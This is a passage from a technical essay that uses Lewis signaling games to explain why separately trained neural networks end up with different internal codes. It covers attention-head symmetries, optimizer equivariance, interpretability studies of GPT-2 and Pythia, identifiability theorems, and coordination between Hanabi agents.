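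The value matrix determines what a head extracts from each position, and the output matrix writes the result to the stream. Between these steps the head only takes a weighted average, so multiplying the value matrix by an invertible matrix changes nothing if the output matrix absorbs the inverse. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) lists this freedom for every head. The query and key matrices determine how much one position attends to another, and only their product matters. However, many current models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on the position, and any change to the query and key matrices must commute with those rotations. According to *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026), this reduces their freedom from k² dimensions to k for a head of width k, or from 16,384 to 128 for a head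 of width 128. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) confirms that the value and output matrices keep all of their freedom.

In some models, a group of heads shares one key matrix and one value matrix, so the whole group must change together. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) proves that if the matrices in this design have full rank, one pair of invertible matrices per group accounts for all the equivalent weights.

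Normalization makes it harder to rotate the residual stream. RMSNorm, the usual form today, divides a vector by its length, which a rotation does not change. It then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, and a rotation would disturb this step because it mixes the coordinates. Multiplying the gains into the next weight matrix before rotating solves the problem.

GPT-2 small has 144 heads of width 64 and a stream 768 numbers wide. Its value and output matrices alone have 589,824 degrees of freedom, and rotating the stream adds about 294,000. Lewis's game has n! signaling systems, so two sender-receiver pairs have a 1 in n! chance of reaching the same one. But if a code can rotate continuously and every rotation is equally likely, the chance of an exact match is zero.

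How much would a reader pick up from a stranger's writer? Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measures how well a writer with matrix W suits a reader with matrix R by the coupling coefficient

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If each side uses a single direction, C is the size of the cosine between the two, and C² is the share of the signal's squared length that the reader picks up. Wang proves that after a random rotation of either side the average of C² is exactly 1/d. This closely resembles the 1/n success rate of strangers in Lewis's game.

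Training shapes how the components of a network can connect to each other. Wang scored every pair of an earlier and a later head in seven GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Pythia models. Before training, 2–3% of pairs scored more than two standard deviations above chance, and about as many scored that far below it. After training, 70–89% were that far from chance in one direction or the other. Many pairs were less aligned than chance would produce, so training had also separated some heads from each other. These scores describe which connections the weights allow, not which ones the model uses on a given text.

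### How chance picks a code

Urn learners start with no preference among the signals, and random draws break the tie. In a network, most of the randomness is in the starting weights. Every rotation of a finished code is exactly as likely as the code itself if two conditions hold. First, a set of starting weights must be as likely as any rotated version of it, which is true if the weights are independent draws from one normal distribution. Second, the optimizer must be *equivariant*, meaning that from a rotated start it follows the rotated path.

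Plain gradient descent meets the condition on the optimizer, but Adam does not. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (5, 0). Gradient descent takes a step proportional to the gradient. Adam divides each coordinate by that coordinate's typical gradient size, so its first step is in the direction (1, 0). In rotated coordinates the same gradient might be (3, 4), and Adam's first step would be in the direction (1, 1). Rotating that step back does not give the original direction, (1, 0).

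*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) sorts nine optimizers by whether they are equivariant. Gradient descent, Muon, Shampoo and a version of Adam with a single shared scale are, while Adam, RMSProp, Lion, Adafactor and signum are not. In one experiment, pairs of networks started as the same function, but one network in each pair had the inside of each attention head rotated. The two networks diverged when trained with Adam, but differed by no more than noise would explain when trained with the equivariant methods.

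Rescaling a head's weights affects optimization more than rotating them does. Multiplying the query weights by c and dividing the key weights by c leaves the head's function unchanged, but *Same Function, Different Gradients* points out that the query gradients are then divided by c and the key gradients multiplied by c. The next step of plain gradient descent therefore changes the function differently than it would have without the rescaling. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) concludes that no standard optimizer is equivariant to the whole range of such rewritings. Which code a network learns is thus still a matter of chance, but equivalent codes are not always equally likely.

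### What limits the choice

The vocabulary fixes the meaning of a language model's inputs and outputs. A given token number stands for the same word in every run, and the last layer must score the same list of words. The vectors just inside the network can still differ between runs, because the embedding matrix that assigns a vector to each token consists of weights and can rotate with the rest of the network.

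*Polymorphism Is Rotation* measured the effect of fixing those vectors as well, using small transformers trained to track nested brackets. In one group, every run after the first used the first run's trained input and output matrices, which stayed frozen. A measure of the mismatch between two runs' weights fell from about 7.5 to about 0.5, though the networks' interior weights still differed.

The MLPs' nonlinearities narrow the choice further. *GaugeQuant* (2026) notes that one can rotate the activations just before the MLP's last matrix and undo the rotation in that matrix, but that the weights before the nonlinearity cannot fully absorb the rotation.

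The residual stream has a *privileged basis* when a trained model uses its coordinates differently from random directions. Part of the evidence that the Adam optimizer causes this is that *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* ruled out layer normalization and the limited precision of computer arithmetic. *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* found that, in a model of 12 million parameters trained on children's stories, the privileged basis disappeared when ordinary stochastic gradient descent replaced Adam.

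Adam favours codes that line up with the coordinates of the stream, but it leaves to chance which coordinate takes which role. It applies the same rule to every coordinate, so swapping two of them at initialization only swaps them in the trained network. The continuous range of possible codes shrinks to something like Lewis's n! labelings.

Another objection is that activations, unlike the signals in Lewis's game, can be more or less similar to one another. Activations are vectors, and a linear reader responds to similar vectors in similar ways. Small errors therefore do less damage if similar inputs get similar vectors, as in Bauch's noisy code, where neighbouring quarters of a square had similar words. The pattern of similarities could recur across networks even if the directions do not.

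A vector can also be a sum of separate messages. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (Freeborn, 2025) shows why standard urn models do not capture this. One sender reports whether a garment is a dress or a suit, another reports whether it is red or blue, and the receiver must identify one of the four combinations. The usual receiver has an urn for each pair of messages. If the second sender replaces "red" with an unknown word, this receiver can no longer interpret "dress" when it arrives with that word, and it loses about one of the two bits of information on average. Freeborn's alternative receiver has an urn for each single message and adds up their contents, with an extra step that sharpens the choice. It loses only about half a bit. Freeborn notes that this receiver is a simple neural network. Unlike whole signals in Lewis's game, then, mismatched codes can fail in part,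 and a reader could misread one part of a vector and still use the rest.

### Attention heads that communicate along a line

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, worked out an internal code in GPT-2 small in unusual detail. They used prompts such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Earlier research had found the attention heads that produce this answer. A duplicate-token head detects that "John" has occurred before, inhibition heads pass on which name to avoid, and a mover head copies the other name to the output.

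Coupling scores for whole heads were too noisy to reveal these connections, so Merullo and colleagues used singular value decomposition to split each head's 64-dimensional write matrix into 64 parts, each writing along a single direction. In every inhibition head, one or two parts matched the mover head much better than the rest. In head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6), one part scored five standard deviations above the average. Deleting the best-matching part from a single inhibition head usually reduced the mover head's preference for the right name by 7% to 14%.

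Replacing an inhibition head's output with points along its line made the mover head avoid the first name in the sentence on one side of zero and the second name on the other. This happened whatever the names were, so the signal indicates a position. Swapping these signals between two nearly identical prompts removed 97.5% of the model's preference for the correct name, but the answer changed in only 35% of cases.

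Pythia-160m has a similar division of labour, and the channel between its heads is also low-dimensional. Inhibition head 6.6 sends its signal to mover head 9.5 mostly along one direction, with the two names again on opposite sides of zero. The head numbers and the number of inhibition heads differ between the two models. The algebra does not determine the direction. Nor does it determine which side stands for the first name, because reversing the sign in both the writer and the reader would change nothing. Since the models also differ in architecture and training data, this comparison cannot show how much of the difference is due to the seed.

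Some connections may need more dimensions. Merullo and colleagues found no such dominant part in the connection that feeds GPT-2's *induction heads*, which copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Wang also studied induction, but looked for directions that the whole model relies on. In each of six GPT-2 and Pythia models, Wang found the ten stream directions that couple most strongly with all the heads and embedding matrices together, then kept the two most closely tied to position. Removing those two directions destroyed 82% to 96% of the models' ability to copy a repeated random sequence, compared with at most 3% for random pairs of directions.

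This looks like a role that recurs in every model, though the directions have to be found separately in each one. But removing them also damaged ordinary prediction. In the Pythia models, the loss on normal text rose by more than 8 nats, which means the typical probability of the correct next token fell by a factor of over 3,000. The two directions are therefore very unlikely to be specific to copying in those models.

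### Crowded channels and partial pooling

The two-layer linear network has no trap like partial pooling. Braun and colleagues cite a proof that every local minimum of its loss is a global one if the hidden layer is at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output. Training can still get stuck for other reasons. If both layers start at zero, both gradients are zero, because changing one layer alone has no effect on the output. But if one weight in each layer moves slightly, by ε and δ, the output changes by an amount proportional to εδ, with no offsetting penalty. In partial pooling, the gain of εδ comes with a penalty of ε/2 + δ/2, which is always larger.

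For real transformers, the closest parallel may be the inhibition signal in GPT-2. Merullo and colleagues gave the model a shopping list, repeated all but one of the items in a different order, and tested whether it would name the missing one. Moving a single inhibition head's signal along its direction could direct the mover head to the first or last item, but did not distinguish between the items in the middle. Three such directions combined gave each item a separate region, though the regions began to break up at around nine or ten items. When the researchers set the signal to the correct region, accuracy rose from 64% to 86% with three items. With eight items it reached about 51%, roughly the unmodified model's accuracy with four.

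Merullo and colleagues describe the problem as a limit on capacity. It looks like pooling, since several states share one signal, but that reading is an inference. A counterpart to partial pooling would also require that no small change to the weights lowers the loss, which they did not test. Separating the items in long lists might simply have done little to lower GPT-2's loss.

### Matching labels for entities and attributes

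If a text says that Ana lives in Peru and Ben lives in Kenya, a model has to keep track of which name goes with which country. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models from the Pythia and LLaMA families do this with pairs of *binding vectors*. One vector marks the entity (Ana) and the other marks the attribute (Peru), so that a later component can match them.

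This is close to a pure convention, since the vectors only need to show which items belong together. However, random vectors did not work as substitutes. Working vectors lie in a particular subspace, and points between or beyond two working vectors often work as well. The models could reliably tell apart vectors that were far from each other in this subspace, but confused close ones. The label works the same way in both families, and its subspace has the same geometry. Rotating the stream would move the subspace but preserve all the distances in it, so the task does not determine where the subspace lies. After training, the location is fixed, because later components read only the vectors that training has fitted them to.

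The mechanism also had more parts than the early work suggested. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on ten binding tasks. The models located an item by its position in the text, but this signal was reliable only near the beginning and end, and blurred in the middle. They supplemented it with a lexical mechanism, which finds an item through the word bound to it, and a reflexive one, which uses a pointer to the item itself. The same mixture across nine models is good evidence that they share an algorithm, but not that they share vectors. A binding vector from one model could be useless in another that has all three mechanisms.

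### Huge constants in changing places

*Massive activations* are a handful of numbers in the residual stream that are thousands of times larger than the typical one. They allow the most direct test because researchers can identify them by their coordinates. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found them in coordinates 1415 and 2533 of LLaMA2-7B, where they reached about 2,600 compared with a median of 0.2. They were in coordinates 2100 and 4743 in LLaMA2-13B, and in 2070 and 3398 in Mixtral-8x7B.

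Massive activations barely depend on the text. Setting them to zero in LLaMA2-7B lowered average accuracy on five benchmarks from 69% to 37%, but setting them to their average values did not change it. They therefore work as constants and carry almost no message about the input. They occur mostly at the first token and at punctuation, and heads direct much of their attention to those tokens. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so its attention has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant.

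Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that massive activations arise and disappear in a similar way in every Llama and Qwen model they examined. One or two early blocks write the huge values into the residual stream, which carries them through the middle of the network until late blocks cancel them by adding the opposite values. The affected coordinates rise together and in nearly fixed proportions. These models all normalize the input of each block but leave the stream itself unnormalized, and the paper attributes the link between massive activations and concentrated attention to this design choice. The pattern recurs because the models are built alike. Language modelling does not require it, since a different arrangement suppressed the massive activations without making the model worse at predicting text.

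*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) compares runs of the same model that differ only in the seed. A table in the paper ranks the three largest coordinates at the token that attracts the most attention, for three runs of Pythia-410m and two of a model with 51 million parameters.

| Rank | Pythia, default run | Pythia, seed 1 | Pythia, seed 2 | Smaller model, seed 1337 | Smaller model, seed 2024 |
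|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 357 | 110 | 424 | 207 | 263 |
| Second | 130 | 345 | 584 | 399 | 114 |
| Third | 966 | 27 | 216 | 308 | 399 |

The three Pythia runs have no coordinate in common. The two smaller models share coordinate 399. Two random sets of three coordinates out of 512 would overlap less than 2% of the time. This single match is weak evidence that some coordinates are favored, but so few runs cannot show that all coordinates are equally likely. The seed also affected how many coordinates filled the role (one to three), the layer where the large values first appeared, and the token where they occurred.

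Within a run, the choice of large coordinates was settled early and did not change afterward. In the default Pythia-410m run, the final three largest coordinates were in place by about step 4,000 of 143,000. In one of the smaller models, the largest value moved from coordinate 221 to 308 and then to 207, where it stayed from about step 5,000. McClendon and colleagues also found that Adam's rescaling sustains the large coordinates. The raw gradient was about a hundred times too weak to offset weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, but it was strong enough after Adam divided each gradient by its typical size. They could not determine why some large coordinates survived and others collapsed.

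This is the only one of the three codes for which the comparison changes nothing but the random seed. The result agrees with the argument from signaling games, since the role appears in each run but the coordinate that fills it changes. A researcher can expect a retrained model with the same architecture to have massive activations, but has to find their coordinates again.

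## How noise, cost and the output narrow the choice of code

The loss on the training data is the same for every code that a symmetry connects, but other factors in training can affect which of these codes a network learns. Engineers usually add a penalty on large weights, the updates are noisy, and the last layer has to give a probability to every word in a fixed list. If one of these factors favours the same structure in every run, separately trained networks will have more in common than the symmetries alone suggest.

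### Four classes of optimal solution

Braun and colleagues derived formulas for every pair of layers, writer W₁ and reader W₂, that gives the two-layer linear network the lowest possible squared error on the training data. The formulas apply regardless of how the network was trained to reach that error.

Much of the freedom comes from inputs that do not matter for the answer. Suppose the network scores reviews for sentiment, and the input also includes each review's length, which is irrelevant to the score. The writer can still pass the length to the hidden layer, as long as the reader cancels it out. If the input also includes the number of photos, and no training review had any, the writer's weights on that number can take any value. Braun and colleagues sort the optimal solutions into four classes by what else they minimise. In the table, X is the matrix of training inputs and ‖ ‖² is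 the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

| Class | What it minimises besides the error | What stays free |
|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | Almost any hidden geometry, and any response to input directions absent from the data |
| Least-squares | The whole input–output map, ‖W₂W₁‖² | Almost any hidden geometry |
| Minimum representation norm | Hidden activations and reader weights, ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² | A rotation or reflection, and the writer's weights on input directions absent from the data |
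| Minimum weight norm | All the weights, ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | A rotation or reflection |

Hidden geometry here means the inner products between the hidden vectors of all pairs of training inputs. These numbers determine every length, angle and distance, so two sets of hidden vectors with the same inner products differ only by a rotation or reflection.

The first two classes include the network whose hidden vectors form an elephant. The similarities between those vectors reflected the drawing and not the hierarchy of items that the network had learned. In the minimum-representation-norm solution, items closer in the hierarchy had more similar hidden vectors. In the minimum-weight-norm solution, the similarities reflected both the hierarchy and chance resemblances between the input vectors. The activations of individual neurons still looked arbitrary in both minimum-norm solutions.

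The two-layer example from the discussion of weight symmetries shows how a cost, here the sum of squared weights, narrows the choice. Let the training inputs be (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that W₁X equals W₁ and the two minimum-norm classes coincide. The first network, with W₁ = [1 2; 0 1] and W₂ = [1 0; 1 1], has a cost of 6 + 3 = 9. The second, with W₁ = [1 3; 0 2] and W₂ = [1 −½; 1 0], computes the same function at a cost of 14 + 2.25 = 16.25. A version with the two hidden vectors at right angles has a cost of 17. The minimum is 2√17, or about 8.25, and every network that reaches it has a cosine similarity of 5/√42, or about 0.77, between the two hidden vectors. Rotating both vectors and W₂ together leaves the cost unchanged, so the cost determines the structure but not the labels, as in a Voronoi language.

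Even this remaining freedom is enough to make a probe fail. Braun and colleagues let a network's weights drift at random among equally good solutions. A linear decoder fitted to the hidden layer at the start soon failed, although the network still computed the same function.

### Noise in the inputs and noise in the weights

Good generalization does not push a network towards the minimum-norm classes. Braun and colleagues looked for the optimal solutions with the lowest error on a second, unseen dataset, and found that this requirement constrains only the product W₂W₁, so any code that gives the right product generalizes equally well.

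Input noise has the same limitation. If every input receives independent noise with variance σ², the expected loss is (σ²/2)‖W₂W₁‖² plus a constant. Minimizing this loss selects the least-squares class, which still includes the elephant.

Noise in the weights is different. Suppose random errors Ξ₁ and Ξ₂ disturb the writer and the reader. The output for x then changes by

W₂Ξ₁x + Ξ₂W₁x + Ξ₂Ξ₁x

The first term is an error in the writer, which the reader's weights multiply. The second is an error in the reader, which the hidden activations multiply. The average size of the third does not depend on the code. For P training examples, and noise variances that Braun and colleagues scaled to simplify the result, the expected loss is

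(1/2P)(‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² + c)

where c is a constant. Only the minimum-representation-norm solutions minimise this.

The formula penalizes odd codes for two reasons. If a code represents something important with a small activation, the reader needs large weights to recover it, and those weights amplify every error in the writer. If a code has large activations for something that isn't needed to compute the output, every error in the reader's weights adds more noise to the output. An elephant-shaped code gets a high penalty because its activations have to form the drawing as well as support the task.

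Braun and colleagues tested the same ideas on networks with 1,024 hidden ReLU neurons, trained to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They first showed that a nonlinear classifier can also have a very strange code, by reshaping the hidden activations for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants. This did not change the predicted digit for any image in the training set.

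They then took networks trained from eight random starts and rewrote each in four ways that preserved its function exactly. They rescaled neurons, added neurons with no effect on the output, duplicated neurons while halving their outgoing weights, or changed the first layer's response to input directions absent from the training images. Without noise, none of these changes raised the test error. Input noise harmed only the networks with the altered first-layer response. Weight noise harmed the other three kinds more than the originals, but it harmed the networks with duplicated neurons least of the three because the duplicates' errors partly averaged out.

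This matches the linear theory. But the researchers built the fragile codes by hand, so the experiment shows that such codes perform worse under noise, not that ordinary training avoids them for that reason.

### Wider networks have more room for odd codes

*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. It proves that the symmetries it studies change the hidden activations only by adding, duplicating or rescaling features. The hidden geometry is therefore a sum of an essential part, which comes from features the function needs, and an auxiliary part, which comes from features whose effects on the output cancel.

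The auxiliary part can dominate. One can make a ReLU network resemble another without changing its outputs by adding the other network's neurons in groups whose effects on the output cancel, then scaling up their activations until they outweigh everything else. Theiss and colleagues measured resemblance by the correlation between two networks' tables of inner products, and proved that adding neurons widens the range of possible scores until it reaches limits that do not depend on the function the network computes. With ten test inputs in general position (which requires at least nine input dimensions), 44 neurons beyond the minimum are enough to bring the correlation with any chosen geometry arbitrarily close to 1 or −1.

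A penalty on the weights removes this freedom too. A neuron that contributes nothing to the output still adds to the penalty, so the lowest-penalty networks have no such neurons. Each remaining feature counts towards the geometry in proportion to its contribution to the function. Theiss and colleagues illustrate this with six two-neuron networks that solve XOR, the task of detecting whether exactly one of two inputs is on. For each of the six functions these networks compute, the lowest-penalty networks have the same geometry at every width from two neurons up. The proof requires some conditions on the features, which all six examples meet, and it does not cover deeper networks.

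The result also weakens a popular explanation of universality, that harder tasks have fewer solutions and so force networks to learn the same one. Theiss and colleagues point out that models tend to get larger as their tasks get harder, and extra width allows more codes. A harder task therefore need not narrow the choice unless there is some cost on the implementation.

### Costs that training imposes

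The most common explicit penalty is *weight decay*, which in its simplest form adds a small multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss. In the two-layer linear network, a very small penalty of this kind selects the minimum-weight-norm class of solutions.

Starting from small weights has a similar effect without any penalty. When gradient descent takes extremely small steps on the full dataset, the difference W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ keeps its initial value throughout training. Two runs that start with large random weights therefore end with different values of this difference. If the weights start close to zero, the difference stays close to zero, so the layers are nearly balanced, as they are in the minimum-weight-norm solutions. Braun and colleagues trained their MNIST networks from small weights, and the resulting similarities between images followed the digit classes.

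A third cost comes from the noise of *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), which computes each step from a few randomly chosen examples. To a first approximation, SGD minimises the loss plus the average squared size of the gradient for a single example, multiplied by the step size. In the two-layer linear network, the gradients are W₂ᵀexᵀ for the writer and ehᵀ for the reader, where e is the output error and h the hidden vector. At an optimal solution, e is only the noise in the labels. If that noise is independent of the input and equally strong in each of N outputs, the average squared gradient is proportional to

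N · E‖h‖² + ‖W₂‖² · E‖x‖²

where E is the average over the data. Apart from the multipliers, these are the two terms that appear under weight noise. So in this simple case, SGD favours the same hidden geometry as a need to tolerate errors in the weights.

Ziyin and Chuang (2025) prove a much broader result in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that large models converge on similar representations even when their architectures and data differ. Ziyin and Chuang consider stacks of linear layers between two fixed, invertible linear maps that represent the rest of a model. Two such networks may have different widths, depths and surrounding maps, and each may receive the same inputs in a different invertible encoding. Ziyin and Chuang show that, among the solutions with the lowest loss, the gradient penalty alone selects those in which every hidden layer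 of one network matches every hidden layer of the other, up to rotation and overall scale. Most lowest-loss solutions lack this property because of the weight symmetries.

The proof depends on the output error being independent of the input, which separates the effect of the activations from that of the gradients. It also assumes that both networks reach a global minimum, and it replaces SGD with the approximate formula in the limit of very small steps. Ziyin and Chuang characterise the lowest points of that formula but do not show that training reaches them.

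They also list six ways to lose the alignment, such as giving each network some information that the other lacks, transforming the labels, or stopping at a suboptimal point. Weight decay is on the list, though it determines the geometry in the theory of Braun and colleagues. The two results are compatible because the minimum-weight-norm geometry depends partly on how the inputs are encoded, so weight decay makes two networks agree only when they receive the same encoding. The minimum-representation-norm geometry is the same for every invertible encoding.

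Language models violate most of these assumptions. Their layers are nonlinear, and the next word is much harder to predict after some texts than after others, so the error depends on the input. They are also usually trained with Adam and weight decay. Ziyin and Chuang cite a similarity score of about 0.2 for real models, where their theorem would give 1. The proof is best read as showing that training noise can select one geometry out of infinitely many, not as an estimate of how closely real models agree.

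### What the output probabilities determine

Even without any cost, two models that give the same output probabilities cannot have unrelated vectors in their last layer. A language model computes the probability of the next word y after a text x as

p(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x) · g(y))

where f(x) is the last hidden vector and g(y) is a learned vector for the word. Statisticians call a model *identifiable* if its output distribution determines its parameters. Neural networks are not identifiable in this sense, because of their symmetries. But Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that the output distribution determines the function f up to an invertible linear map.

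The proof is short. In the first model, the logarithm of the odds of "great" against "terrible" is (g(great) − g(terrible)) · f(x). In the second model it is the same expression with its own vectors, f′ and g′. The models give equal probabilities, so the two numbers are equal for every text. Each pair of words thus gives one linear equation between f(x) and f′(x). If the hidden vectors have M coordinates, one needs M pairs of words. Putting the differences between word vectors into the columns of the matrices L and L′ gives

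L′ᵀf′(x) = Lᵀf(x), and so f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀf(x)

The matrix (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ does not depend on the text, so it translates every hidden vector of one model into the other's. If a linear probe can recover sentiment from the last layer of one model, a suitably translated probe can recover it from the other. Distances and angles may still differ, since the translation can be any invertible matrix.

The last step requires both matrices to be invertible, which Roeder and colleagues call the *diversity condition*. If the last layer has M coordinates, this takes at least M + 1 possible outputs. GPT-2 small has enough, with about 50,000 tokens and 768 coordinates, but a classifier with ten classes can meet the condition only if its last layer has at most nine coordinates.

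Related theorems for other training methods have their own diversity conditions, and small violations can have large effects. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) used artificial data with ten underlying dimensions to study contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar vectors to the two inputs in a related pair. The diversity condition for this method concerns how the two inputs vary. When the researchers kept one of the ten dimensions constant within pairs, a measure of linear identifiability (R², where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.97 to 0.02.

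The theorem by Roeder and colleagues covers only the last layer, whereas most interpretability work on language models concerns earlier layers. Roeder and colleagues compared the four published sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, using a score that equals 1 when a linear map relates two sets of activations perfectly. The last layers scored much higher than three earlier layers. This fits the theorem, although the theorem does not strictly apply because the four models give different output probabilities.

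Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, extended the theory to intermediate layers. The idea is that if the later layers barely change distances, the output fixes the distances in the earlier layer as well. Two training runs then agree there up to a rotation, a reflection and a shift, with a remaining error of at most

c · √(2L + L²) · Δ

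where 1 + L bounds how much the later layers stretch or shrink small distances, and c and Δ do not depend on the model. The bound loosens quickly. The square root is about 0.14 when the layers change distances by at most 1%, and 0.46 when they change them by at most 10%. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to test in practice.

They also show that independent component analysis can remove much of the remaining rotation. This method looks for axes along which the activations vary as independently as possible. If it finds the same axes in both runs, only their order and signs remain arbitrary, much like the labels in Lewis's game.

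### When the outputs are only nearly equal

Two separately trained language models never give exactly the same probabilities. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) showed in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that nearly equal outputs do not guarantee nearly equivalent representations when closeness is measured by *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, the quantity that standard training reduces.

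The counterexample from Nielsen and colleagues resembles the relabelings of a signaling system. In the first model, equal-length vectors for the possible outputs are arranged around a circle, and each input's hidden vector lies near the vector for its correct output. The second model shuffles the outputs around the circle and moves each cluster of inputs along with its output. If the output vectors are long, both models give nearly all the probability to the correct answer, and their predictions differ only in how they divide the rest. When Nielsen and colleagues increased the length from 3 to 18, the divergence between the models fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average linear correlation between their hidden vectors stayed at or below 0.001.

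This happens because the KL divergence gives little weight to unlikely answers. Lewis's game is similar, in that the payoff does not determine which states should be neighbours. In many texts only a few next words are plausible, so the problem could affect language models too.

Nielsen and colleagues found a similar shuffle in image classifiers they trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, with only two coordinates in the last layer. The cluster of trucks lay between cars and ships in one run, and between cars and horses in another. The two runs had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but a linear correlation of only 0.55. This shows that equally good models can have different geometry. However, the KL divergence between the runs was about 1.1, which is not small, so the example does not show what happens when the models' outputs nearly coincide.

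*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) proves that if two models have nearly the same *logits*, their last-layer vectors must be close to linearly related. Logits are the scores f(x) · g(y) before the model turns them into probabilities. Logit distance is a stricter measure than KL divergence because a difference in the logit of an unlikely word counts as much as one for a likely word. A small KL divergence guarantees the same near-linear relation only if no probability falls below some minimum τ, and even then the squared distance between the logits can be as large as 4(log τ)²/τ times the divergence. With 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million, which makes the guarantee useless for a language model.

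The choice of measure had a large effect in an experiment on *distillation*, which trains a student model to reproduce a teacher's outputs. The teacher classified bird images into 33 classes, and its training also let a linear probe read attributes such as crest colour.

| Model | Accuracy on bird classes | Accuracy of a linear probe for attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% |
| Student trained to match probabilities (KL) | 93% | 6% |
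| Student trained to match logits | 92% | 75% |

Random guessing among the 33 attributes would be right about 3% of the time. The first student was the best classifier of the three, but it had lost nearly all the information the probe could read in the teacher. The researchers have not yet run the experiment on language models.

Trained networks are often more similar than these theorems guarantee. In the 2025 experiments on artificial data, Nielsen and colleagues trained networks from twenty seeds at widths from 16 to 256, and the wider networks had more similar outputs and representations. Theiss and colleagues proved that extra width allows a greater variety of codes, so training must reach only some of them. In their 2026 paper, Nielsen and colleagues suggest that the way networks learn early in training may partly explain this.

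## Many partners and a shared starting point

Penalties, noise and the fixed vocabulary all act on one network at a time. Codes could also agree because a writer may need a code that many readers can use, or because several networks may inherit their code from a common ancestor. Research on *emergent communication*, in which trained agents invent their own codes, shows that agents that were not trained together communicate badly when neither applies.

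### Teams that fail with strangers

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Together they build a stack of cards in each of five colours, in order, for at most 25 points. A player can use one of the team's limited hints to point out which of a partner's cards have a certain colour or number. Good teams give these hints extra meanings, such as "play your newest card".

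In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained twelve Hanabi agents with a leading method called SAD, using three seeds for each of four network architectures. Each agent learned by playing with itself, which is called *self-play*. The agents averaged 23.97 points with themselves but only 2.52 in *cross-play*, where they played with agents from other runs. In one pair, an agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

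Hu and colleagues use a simpler game to explain the problem. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine, but nothing distinguishes these levers from each other, so two strangers trained this way match one time in nine and average 0.11 points. The tenth lever is the only one with a different value, so two strangers who both notice this can choose it and score 0.9 every time.

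Other-Play applies the same idea to larger games. Let J(π¹, π²) be the expected score when the players use strategies π¹ and π², and let φ be a relabeling of the game that leaves its rules unchanged. Self-play looks for the strategies that maximise J(π¹, π²). Other-Play instead maximises the average of

J(π¹, φ(π²))

over all such relabelings. In Hanabi, these are the 120 ways to permute the colours. In every training game each agent sees the colours in its own random permutation, so one agent's blue may be its partner's red. A convention that depends on a particular colour then brings no benefit, and the agents learn to do without it.

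Other-Play raised the average cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32 points. When the agents also had to predict whether each card was playable, it raised the score from 17.65 to 22.07. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

Other-Play only removes conventions that treat interchangeable things differently. Agents can still use a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and one agent did. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reported a larger gap for Other-Play agents in three-player games, with 23.98 points in self-play and 17.36 in cross-play. Other-Play also needs a list of the game's symmetries in advance.

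### Coordination with strangers in 2025 and 2026

A simpler remedy worked better in Hanabi. Many training methods include an *entropy bonus*, a small reward for keeping choices random so that the agent keeps exploring. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, used a standard method but raised this bonus well above its usual level. After training, they made each agent always take its most probable action. The table shows average scores with a bonus of 0.01 and with a higher one (0.05 for two to four players, 0.08 for five).

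| Players | Self-play, low bonus | Cross-play, low bonus | Self-play, high bonus | Cross-play, high bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

One example, Lewis's two-state game with some extra moves, shows why this works. Alice sees a cat or a dog and signals "on" or "off". The team gains 10 points if Bob guesses the animal correctly and loses 10 if he guesses wrong. Each of the two signaling systems earns 10 points, but an Alice using one and a Bob using the other lose 10 every time. Alice can also give up 3 points to show Bob the animal, for a total of 7, or end the game for 1 point. A large entropy bonus keeps the signals and guesses so random that "on" and "off" never acquire reliable meanings. Showing the animal then becomes the best option, and it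 works even between partners who haven't played together before.

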